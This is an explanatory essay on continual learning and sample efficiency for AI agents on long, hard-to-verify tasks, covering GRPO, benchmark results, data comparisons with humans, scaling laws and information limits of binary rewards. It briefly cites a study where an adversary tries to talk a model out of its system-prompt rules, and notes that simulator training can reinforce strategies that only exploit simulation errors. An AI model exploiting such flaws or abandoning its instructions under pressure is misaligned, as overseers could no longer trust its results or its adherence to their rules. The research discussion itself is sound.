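# Continual learning and sample efficiency on long tasks that are hard to verify

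## Why long, hard-to-verify tasks demand learning from few attempts

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep improving from its own work after its release, without losing the abilities it already had. Sample efficiency is how much a system improves for each example, attempt or piece of outside feedback it gets. Both subjects are older than large language models, but they have become pressing again because companies now use language models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running code, searching the web or operating other software. Some of the work people want from agents takes weeks, and often nobody can say at the end whether it went well. A person who does such work for a year usually gets better at it, but whether an agent can do the same depends on how its model learns.

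### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to grade the predictions because the text contains the correct answers, and a page of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand corrections.

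Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to finish tasks rather than just continue a text. The model tries a task, a scoring procedure rates the try, and the training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attempt is one complete try at a task, from the first action to the end (the technical literature calls it an episode, rollout or trajectory). An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of an attempt, and it is binary if the only possible scores are success and failure. A verifier is the procedure that decides between the two, such as a set of software tests. The pass rate, p, is the probability that the current agent succeeds at a task in one attempt.

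The mathematics of this kind of training goes some way to explain its appetite for attempts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that training should raise, the expected reward J. This is the reward R(τ) of each possible attempt τ, weighted by the probability that the model produces that attempt. No computer can sum over every possible attempt, so the program must estimate from a sample how a small change in the weights would affect J. The probability of an attempt is a long product of the probabilities of the model's actions and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they vanish on differentiation and leave the policy gradient:

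∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, E for an average over attempts, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the model takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The formula weights every action in an attempt by the attempt's final reward, so training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. This requires only attempts and scores, not a theory of the environment. But if an agent takes 2,000 sensible steps and then a ruinous one, all 2,001 get the same reward. Credit assignment means finding out which steps caused the result. It is easier with dense feedback, which covers many steps or tokens of an attempt and not only its end.

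A raw reward also says nothing about how the model usually does on the task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each attempt with others at the same task. The model makes a group of G attempts. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, attempt i with reward rᵢ then receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

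that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the actions in the successes more probable and the actions in the failures less so, within limits that keep a single update small. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, and the rewards give no direction in which to change the weights.

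DeepSeek could use groups of 16 because mathematics and coding problems are quick to attempt and check. To train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek graded them with simple rules, comparing final answers with known solutions or running code against tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Long runs are normal for such methods, and Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), refers to thousands or millions of batches.

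A model can also improve without any change to its weights by using information in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user corrects the layout of a table once, the model will often use the right layout for the rest of the conversation. The improvement ends with the conversation unless the agent saves the correction somewhere.

### What counts as continual learning, and as efficient

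Most companies train a model, release it, and leave its weights unchanged until the next version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states that, as a result, "deployed models do not learn from user interaction". Although the weights stay fixed, the whole agent may still learn somewhat by keeping notes.

In their 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This is close to a yes-or-no test and easy to pass. A coding agent qualifies if it keeps a file of lessons about a codebase and reads it before each session. A continual learner is more effective the more it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and keeps the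 capabilities it had. Researchers call a severe loss of existing capabilities catastrophic forgetting. They have known since 1989 that a neural network can overwrite old knowledge as it learns something new, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models may suffer more from it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that takes agents through sequences of professional assignments, puts a similar definition into symbols:

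(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ is the agent's weights, s is everything it retains outside them, and e is the experience available at stage n. The rule U updates the agent using that experience. If the weights stay fixed, the agent can learn only by changing s.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, uses "continual learning" more narrowly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), to mean updating a model's weights from its experience in deployment. The wider sense is more useful to someone building an agent because it leaves open where to store a lesson. It also covers methods that move a lesson from one store to another. Self-distillation, for instance, trains a model to match, without some extra information, the predictions it makes with that information. To test whether any of this helps, one can run an agent with access to what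 it learned from earlier tasks (stateful) and again without it (stateless).

Sample efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For every step in the real game, however, the system plays dozens of simulated games internally, so it is very efficient per hour of real play but much less efficient per game if simulated games count. For an agent at work, real attempts and the time of people who can judge them are scarce, so sample efficiency should be measured against those. Computing time is also a cost, but money can buy more of it.

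### Late results and unclear results

Length and difficulty of verification are separate problems, though people often conflate them. An election campaign takes months, but at the end everyone knows who won. Judging whether a draft paper contains an important idea may take ten minutes, but no clear result follows, even a year later. A ministry that rewrites a school curriculum has both problems. It waits years for the pupils to grow up, and even then it can hardly separate the effect of the curriculum from everything else that changed.

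Waiting longer for a result leaves time for fewer attempts and spreads each reward over more steps. If the result is unclear, the reward itself is doubtful, however many attempts there are. Faster computers may shorten some long tasks, but they don't help determine whether an idea was important.

A task with a clear result may still allow few attempts. A court case ends in a verdict, but nobody can try the same case a thousand times with small changes to the argument. A programming exercise is replayable, meaning that a developer can reset it and run it many times in parallel under identical conditions, each time in a fresh copy of the codebase.

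Suppose a company has an agent that carries out machine-learning research projects. Each project takes two weeks, so the agent completes about 25 a year, and each addresses a different question. Senior researchers read the final report and judge the project a success or a failure. They judge 10% to be successes (p = 0.1), so the agent has two or three successes in a typical year. Their judgments are sometimes wrong. A result that looked solid may fail to replicate, or a project they dismissed may turn out to matter.

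At 25 attempts a year, DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would take about 213,000 years. The research agent would need far fewer attempts than R1-Zero did, because it would start from a model that had already learned to reason. But it would probably still need more than 25.

GRPO fails here for a simpler reason. With only one attempt per project, the group mean is that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero whether the project succeeded or failed. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, exclude GRPO from their study of deployed agents because it relies on group statistics, while a real environment usually allows one try per scenario. They tested methods that can use single attempts on a stream of 100 scenarios, in which the model had to follow the rules in a system prompt while an adversary tried to talk it out of them. With self-distillation, a small model averaged 61.2%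 success on scenarios it had not yet trained on, against 27.2% for the untrained model. So a model can learn a good deal from single attempts, at least when they are short and a verifier scores each one, but the research agent would need four years to collect a hundred attempts.

### From few attempts to continual learning

The argument that joins the two subjects has four steps:

1. Deployment gives an agent few attempts at any one kind of long task.
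2. When such a task is also hard to verify, the result leaves it unclear how good the attempt was and which steps made it so.
3. An agent with few and ambiguous results can improve only if it learns a great deal from each attempt.
4. It must also keep what it learns, or the next attempt will go no better than the last.

Patel also writes that "sample efficiency and continual learning are actually deeply connected problems", because a model at work gets relatively little data and needs sample efficiency to learn from it.

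A crude calculation shows why the research agent needs both abilities. Suppose each project adds one percentage point to its pass rate. If no gains fade, 25 projects raise the pass rate from 10% to 35%. If a tenth of the accumulated gains fades between projects, the agent ends the year at about 19%, and if half fades, it levels off at 12%. An agent that forgets nothing but gains only a tenth of a point per project ends at 12.5%, hardly better than the one that forgets half.

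A model that serves many customers can learn from many attempts, but pooling them helps less with knowledge specific to one customer. A thousand copies of the research agent would complete 25,000 projects a year. Pooling already works for Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that learns from which suggested edits programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. But those requests all train the same skill. Patel knows of no deployed model that learns different things for different users, and much of what a new employee must learn, such as how the firm's systems fit together and which of its habits cause trouble, is of little use elsewhere. Volume alone has not been enough for research either. Subramani and colleagues observe that language-model agents together accumulate research experience much faster than any person but still do not match capable human researchers at carrying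 a project from start to finish.

There is also disagreement about whether the feedback is sufficient. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that the feedback deployed agents produce in their ordinary work is enough to learn from, even with fixed weights. This must be true for some lessons. During a two-week research project, an agent can learn a lot about whether its code runs from crashed programs and failed commands. It can learn much less from them about whether the question was worth two weeks. That may decide the judges' verdict, which carries at most one bit of information.

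Agents can still fail many long tasks when they get good feedback. In *Continual Learning Exam*, domain experts wrote 16,125 criteria for 600 assignments, and agents that failed an assignment could receive a diagnosis and submit once more. This raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but the best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, still completed only 47.7% of the assignments. Some of the failures may be due to hard assignments rather than poor learning, because the completion rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

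The most serious alternative is that agents may not need to learn much on the job. Patel describes AI companies as betting that enough training on millions of verifiable tasks will produce an agent that can handle unfamiliar, open-ended work from the first day. The agent could keep whatever it still has to learn in its context. There is some support for this. Patel grants that models solve more ambitious problems over longer spans than they used to. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Lambert inferred from OpenAI's description of its Deep Research product that the company had trained the model on the smaller tasks that make up long research, and that prompting and longer running time supplied the rest. Patel doubts that such training will carry over to building a business or winning an election, but he rightly calls the question open.

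If the bet succeeds, the research agent will start well above 10% and have less to learn. It will still have to learn which questions matter to this company and which of its datasets contain errors, because no training run could have included those facts. A very long context does not remove the need for continual learning either. An agent that carries six months of work in its context is a continual learner by Subramani and colleagues' definition, and it still has about a dozen finished projects to draw the right lessons from.

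## Counting the attempts a task allows and the attempts a learner needs

Poor sample efficiency is a problem when a task allows fewer attempts than the agent needs to learn it. If a task allows millions of attempts and the agent needs a hundred thousand, the developer can pay for them and has little reason to look for a method that needs fewer. But a founder cannot launch the same company in the same market again, even with more money. Before working on sample efficiency, a developer should therefore estimate how many attempts the task allows and how many the agent needs.

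### How many attempts a task allows

Programming exercises are the easy case, because a developer can pack the code and its tests into a container, a sealed environment that starts in the same state every time. If a thousand agents work on a thousand copies and an attempt takes an hour, they make 24,000 attempts a day. In general, a replayable task allows

attempts = copies running in parallel × time available / duration of one attempt

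and the developer can raise the number by renting more computers. If the task is not replayable, the agent gets only as many attempts as real occasions arise.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this property, which he calls grindability, matters as much for training as verifiability. His example is an Amazon checkout, which is easy to verify because the order either goes through or doesn't. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Each completed order would also cost money and change the stock, so the second agent would face a slightly different shop.

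A court case is harder to repeat than a task run in a container. A law firm may handle 200 similar cases a year, but each has its own facts, judge and opponent, so the firm never gets the controlled comparison that replay provides, in which a developer changes one action and keeps everything else the same. A new business allows few attempts because each takes years to succeed or fail, and it allows no controlled comparison because the first attempt changes the market that the second enters. Reinforcement learning researchers call such environments reset-free and non-stationary, and Patel notes that learning in them is a known open problem.

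Many long jobs include some parts that are easy to repeat and others that are not. The company with the research agent could start 16 copies of the same two-week project from the same files for 16 times the computing bill, but senior researchers would then have 16 reports to read, and their time may limit the number of attempts before computing does. By contrast, the agent can repair the same crashed training script thousands of times, with a program to check whether the script now runs. It makes sense to count attempts separately for each skill, because an agent may have a million chances to practise debugging but only 25 a year to find out whether it chose a good question.

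### Computer use as a test case

Patel used this distinction in June 2026 to explain why agents had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software through its screen) than at coding and mathematics. Training needs replayable copies of websites and applications, which take people a lot of labour to build. His other reasons included that models see much less high-quality visual data in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He expected rapid progress once AI systems could build faithful copies of applications themselves.

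XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released a suitable test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the same month. Its 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim or completing a visa form, take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The lab built its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout, block bots and have histories that nobody can reproduce. It also made some human contact replayable, with new messages that can arrive while the agent is working and a simulated user that answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

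Building all this took as much work as Patel's argument implies. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials. Two people then completed each task independently to check it. The lab also asked a language model for task ideas, but many of these had unrealistic files, strung together unrelated operations or left loopholes in the scoring. Commercial environments also take a lot of work to build. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds them, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that addresses a single observed failure. At that pace, a thousand environments would take one engineer about 20 years.

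OSWorld 2.0 has two scores that are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines the binary score as the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed per task. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so the two scores can differ widely. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its expected partial score would be 95% but its expected binary score would be only about 25%.

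Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at release, a binary score of 20.6%. Later results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and Steel.dev, which tracks published results.

| Model | Source | Binary | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | Lower of two entries at maximum effort |
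| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | Higher of two entries at maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | none given | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, on tasks that work offline |

These figures are only roughly comparable because, as Steel.dev warns, the June and August 2026 releases differ in their tasks and grading. This may explain why Opus 5 has two quite different entries. Even the lower entry is a large improvement within a few months. Opus 5 also made more progress on the tasks it did not finish, which helped raise its partial score. It passed an average of 54% of the checkpoints on those tasks in its lower entry, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in a newer pair of models.

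Patel's description of computer use as slow is out of date, but his explanation may still be right. He expected fast progress once developers had good copies to train on, though the scores aren't enough to tell whether such training caused the progress.

XLANG Lab's findings are better evidence of why agents were failing in June. The agents carried out individual actions well, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors. Opus 4.8 had already reached 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. By June, then, the length of the work was a bigger obstacle than operating the screen. Practice on cloned websites might stop agents from forgetting constraints,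 but so might practice on any other long task, including a coding task in a container. A shortage of replayable websites therefore probably explains only part of the difficulty.

Replayable tasks can still be expensive. Snorkel AI estimates that one OSWorld 2.0 attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 costs $35.80. At that price, the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would cost about $190 million. A company that ran its own model would probably pay less, and AI companies can afford sums this large. The attempts would also take time. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, so a thousand copies running at once would need about five months.

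### How much data people and models need

The number of attempts a learner needs is harder to estimate because it depends on what the learner already knows. Many discussions start by comparing models with people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. That total is consistent with 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, which gives 210 million. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

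The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens, near the upper end of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million words, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which Patel uses as an example elsewhere, on 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the person's total. A word is slightly more than one token on average, which lowers all these ratios a little. "Tens of thousands to about a million" would be a safer summary.

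The comparison also depends on how much text companies gave their models, which may be far more than a model needs to match an 18-year-old. Models can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on both tax law and organic chemistry, which almost no 18-year-old can do. A fairer comparison would use the smallest amount of text from which a model could learn what an 18-year-old knows, probably well below 15 trillion tokens and well above 200 million.

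Driving is a more direct comparison because the person and the machine learn the same skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of general physical experience. The companies may have to meet a higher safety standard than a new driver, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

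Some people object that evolution gave humans a head start, because billions of years of natural selection correspond to pretraining and a child only has to do the last stage of learning. Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. That is an overestimate, because the genome has roughly 3 billion letters and each carries at most two bits, for a total of less than one gigabyte. The genome could still encode a very good learning procedure. If so, evolution explains why people are sample-efficient, but people still learn from fewer samples than models do.

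Patel adds that educated people learn new skills from little data, while models need a great deal for each new skill even after pretraining. His evidence is the market for expert data. Companies advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, for example, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. This is suggestive, but companies might find that much data worth buying even if a model could learn the skill adequately from a tenth of it.

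Another objection is that people learn from sight, touch and sound as well as from words. Patel accepts that counting the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A person with 100 billion would have used only a thousand times less data than a model trained on 100 trillion. He replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data cannot be the main source of that intelligence. But blind people still hear and touch, and deaf people still see, so their example shows only that people can do without one of these senses, not that they could do without nearly all sensory data.

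### What larger models could save

A more technical objection starts from the fact that larger models learn more from each token. Patel puts current leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and the human brain at 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse corresponds to a parameter, models might need only to grow. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a way to check how much growth would help. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

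L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget a model 1% larger must make do with about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, a small shift in either direction changes nothing, because the gain in one term equals the loss in the other. This gives

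α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so the parameter penalty is β/α times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) · B/D^β.

Now let N grow without limit. The parameter penalty disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, so unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A model 20 times larger, roughly his estimate of the brain's size, would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. If a person learns from 75,000 times less text than a model, unlimited parameters would reduce that ratio to about 8,800.

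This factor applies only if the starting model has the best split. Companies often train smaller models on more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. These models have a larger parameter penalty, so they gain more from growth. Unlimited parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of 12 if the two penalties are equal, and by a factor of 141 if the parameter penalty is three times the data penalty. Closing a gap of 75,000 would require a parameter penalty about 22 times the data penalty, and such a model would be very badly proportioned. The formula also comes from much smaller models than today's, and it describes text prediction, not how efficiently a larger model learns from attempts at a task. Within those limits, it supports Patel's conclusion that growth alone would leave most of the gap open.

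### From data to time and money

Before these debates about data, forecasters worried about the computing cost of long tasks. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the idea of an effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience, measured in seconds of a model's thinking time, that the model must process on average to tell whether a small change to it makes its performance better or worse. The total experience needed for training is then

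number of data points × effective horizon length

and the compute needed rises in proportion. When a model predicts text, the horizon is about a second, because the next token shows at once whether the prediction was good. For a research agent that learns only from the judges' verdict, it is at least two weeks, or 1.2 million seconds. A million data points would take under 12 days of experience in the first case and about 38,000 years in the second.

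The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. If a program crashes a minute after the agent writes it, the horizon for learning to avoid that error is about a minute, even in a two-week project. And if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, a company can do most of its training on short tasks, which cost less. Patel doubts that they do. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. The remark is weak evidence about whether an agent trained on two-hour tasks can run a company, because it was about the length of a model's input, and Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

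Cotra's concern was compute. For tasks that run in a datacentre, companies have since shown that they will buy a lot of it, and running copies in parallel shortens the wait. More computers don't speed up tasks that depend on outside events, such as a court's verdict. For those tasks, the main problem with a long effective horizon is now the calendar time an agent needs.

### When inefficient learning is affordable

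Companies can often afford to learn inefficiently because they train a model once and use it many times. If training a skill costs $1 billion and the model uses it in 10 billion sessions, the training adds ten cents to the cost of each session. Patel, who accepts this argument for common office tasks, imagines a person who could become a competent programmer only after reading every public repository on GitHub. Nobody would train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time, but a model with the same defect can serve everyone. Spreading the cost this way works wherever companies can collect or manufacture enough data. It doesn't help with skills that offer few attempts to learn from, or with facts that matter to a single customer.

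A developer who builds an agent on an existing model can also ignore the trillions of tokens it was trained on, since someone else has already paid for that training. The relevant measure is how much the finished model learns from each new attempt, and in-context learning is much more efficient than training. OpenAI quotes a statement from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So the gap in pretraining data is a poor guide to how fast an agent will learn its job. But the games respond at once to every action, so these results are weaker evidence about work in which the feedback is late or ambiguous.

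For most useful tasks, an agent's main problem may be that it reasons badly or loses track of what it is doing, and a better memory of past attempts would help only a little. One test is to give the same task to a capable person who is new to the organisation. If the newcomer succeeds within two hours and the agent fails, months of learning on the job are unlikely to explain the difference. Many failures on OSWorld 2.0 look like this, with the agent forgetting a constraint that was in its instructions. If the newcomer also fails but a colleague with a year's experience succeeds, the colleague probably relied on something learned on the job.

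Reed raises a different doubt, arguing that some skills need practice however efficient the learner is, because the relevant data does not yet exist. The internet contains a great deal of writing about how to negotiate or close a funding round, but few records of the steps people took. Reed compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the code people post online is the work itself.

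Reed's argument is sound for an agent that has not yet been deployed, although he calls the claim that companies lack the necessary data partly a guess. A deployed agent has some data, and its sample efficiency determines how much it learns from its first ten negotiations. The argument is therefore a reason to deploy agents early and to want them to learn quickly afterwards. It also leaves open how much of the skill transfers to new settings. A good negotiator who moves to a new industry has to learn its customs, but can still use some of what they already know.

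### Practice in a simulator

If real attempts are scarce, an agent might practise on imagined ones. The Atari player EfficientZero, which researchers published in 2021, works this way. It does not know the rules of a game in advance and learns a model of it while playing:

1. One neural network turns the recent screens into a compact list of numbers that represents the state of the game.
2. A second network predicts how that state will change after each possible action, and how many points the action will earn.
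3. A third estimates which actions look promising and how well the game is likely to go from there.
4. Before each real move, a search program uses these networks to try out dozens of possible continuations, and it picks a move that leads to good ones.
5. The training program then adjusts the networks to fit what happened in the game and what the search found.

After each move, the program compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the next real screen. Much of its efficiency comes from this check, which gives its model of the game feedback on every move, even during long stretches when the player scores nothing.

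After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's mean score on a standard set of 26 games was about 190% of the human score. A few very high scores raised the mean, but the median was also slightly above 100%, so the program matched or beat the human reference on about half the games. It makes roughly 100,000 real moves in two hours. It also examines 50 imagined continuations per move, or about 5 million in total, most of them only a few moves long. Researchers count only the real moves when they report its efficiency.

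A learned model can also help an agent keep old skills. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on six Atari games one after another. Their system extends DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its player entirely on play generated by that model. DreamerV3 normally trains its model on a store of recent experience, so earlier games gradually drop out. ARROW splits the same amount of storage in half. One half holds the most recent 262,000 observations, and the other holds a random sample of everything the agent has seen, in chunks of 512 steps, so the model keeps training on the old games while it learns the new one.

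With equal storage, ARROW forgot substantially less than DreamerV3 on the six unrelated games and was about as good at using earlier learning on new games. A third method, which learned without a model of the game, also forgot little, but only because it had never learned the games properly. Anyone who measures forgetting should therefore also check how much the agent had learned. Rewards in the six games differed by a factor of up to a thousand, so Alyahya and colleagues rescaled them using earlier runs on each game alone. A deployed agent that meets a new kind of work would have no such runs.

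Patel proposes a similar method for language models, which he calls dreaming. An agent would use a large amount of compute to write practice environments based on what it had seen in a particular job, then train its weights in them. He describes the idea as much more speculative than learning directly from a session, because the world is harder to simulate than a game.

A game is easy to model because the screen shows most of what matters, the program supplies the score, a joystick offers at most 18 actions, and the rules stay the same. In a business, competitors hide their plans, profits come years later, and there is no fixed list of possible actions. The biggest obstacle is that the simulator also has to be learned from data. EfficientZero can fit its model to 100,000 moves, but the research agent would have to fit a model of its judges to 25 verdicts a year, so the simulator would be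 as short of data as the agent.

A language model could fill some of the gap with general knowledge. It has been trained on many judgments, so it could play the judge while an agent rehearses an argument, as in a mock trial. Reed thinks this fails in principle for markets. Buyers reveal what they want by buying, so part of the information does not exist until someone offers them the product. He says he is not entirely sure he understands the argument well. It is probably too strong, since firms do learn something from market research and from sales of similar products. But for the reason he gives, a simulator is still likely to mispredict how people will respond to something new.

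A simulator's errors also accumulate. If it predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it has only a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 steps without an error. EfficientZero avoids most of this problem by simulating only a few moves ahead before observing the real screen again. An agent that practices a two-year business plan in simulation gets no such correction, and training will reinforce whatever succeeds there, including strategies that work only because the simulation is wrong.

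It therefore makes sense for the research agent to use simulation only for practice that does not require a model of the judges. It can rerun old experiments with new methods, practise on copies of the company's code and compare its predictions with results already on file.

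## Calculating how much a success-or-failure result can teach

The research agent gets 25 success-or-failure verdicts a year. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces uncertainty, sets an upper limit on how much anyone could learn from them. The limit is low, and even lower when successes are rare.

### The limit on a single result

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The less likely an answer was, the more information it contains. Learning that an event with probability q happened provides −log₂ q bits, which is three bits if the event had a one-in-eight chance and zero if it was certain.

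An attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. Weighting the information in each outcome by its probability gives the average information in the result, known as its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At the research agent's pass rate of 10%, a success provides 3.32 bits of information, while a failure provides only 0.15 bits because it was already likely. Nine in ten results are failures, so the average is 0.47 bits per result.

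| Pass rate p | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average, H(p) | Attempts per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |

The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time learns as little from each result as one that fails 99% of the time.

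At 0.47 bits per project, 25 projects provide at most about 11.7 bits a year. Since n bits can single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses, a year of verdicts could at best single out one of about 3,400. If the judges' taste consisted of 12 independent yes-or-no preferences, there would be 4,096 possible combinations, so even a perfect learner could not expect to determine all 12 within the year.

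The real amount is usually much smaller, because luck also affects results. Suppose the company changes how the agent chooses its questions, and thinks it equally likely that the change did nothing or that it doubled the pass rate to 20%. The overall chance of success is then 15%, so the next verdict has an entropy of 0.610 bits. But even if the company knew the true pass rate, its uncertainty about the verdict would still average 0.595 bits. The difference, about 0.014 bits, is called the mutual information, and is how much the company can expect to learn about the change from one verdict. A year's 25 verdicts would provide at most 0.36 bits, but the company needs one bit to be certain whether the change worked. Mistaken verdicts would further reduce the information from each one.

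### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to the verdict. The agent can also learn from the files it reads and the commands that fail, whether or not the project succeeds. For example, an error message that identifies the one corrupted file out of a thousand provides about 10 bits, nearly as much as a year of verdicts.

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, give a general theory of how agents acquire information. They treat the environment as an unknown that the agent gradually identifies from its history, meaning all its actions and everything it has observed. The most that an agent could have learned so far is

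I(environment; history) = H(environment) − H(environment | history)

which is its uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty that remains after it has taken the whole history into account. In this theory the agent computes its reward from the history, so a verdict is just one observation among many.

Lu and colleagues point out that fully identifying a complex environment usually takes far more bits than an agent could store, often infinitely many. The designer therefore has to choose a learning target, which is the information the agent should look for, and what they call an environment proxy, which determines the information it should keep. For example, an agent playing an Atari game receives a great deal of information in each screen image but may keep little more than estimates of how many points each action will lead to. The research agent could reasonably try to learn which of the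 company's datasets contain errors and ignore most of the numbers in them.

Bits are useful only as a means to reward, but they may be a necessary one. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that in one simplified decision problem, each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. That unit of reward has no equivalent in research projects, but the result shows how a shortage of information can directly limit performance.

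### What GRPO does with the results

GRPO makes very little use of what an agent observes along the way, because every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. How strongly a group of attempts changes the model depends on how mixed the results are. If k of G attempts at a task succeed, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update from that task is

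g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ is the average change in the weights that would make the successful attempts more probable, and s̄₋ is the corresponding average for the failed ones. The difference between them sets the direction of the update, and σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, scales it. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 if four attempts succeed, 0.33 if one does, and zero if none or all do.

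If each of the G attempts in a group succeeds independently with probability p, they all get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When p is low, nearly all groups with identical results are ones where every attempt failed.

| Pass rate p | Groups of 8 with no update | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
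| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
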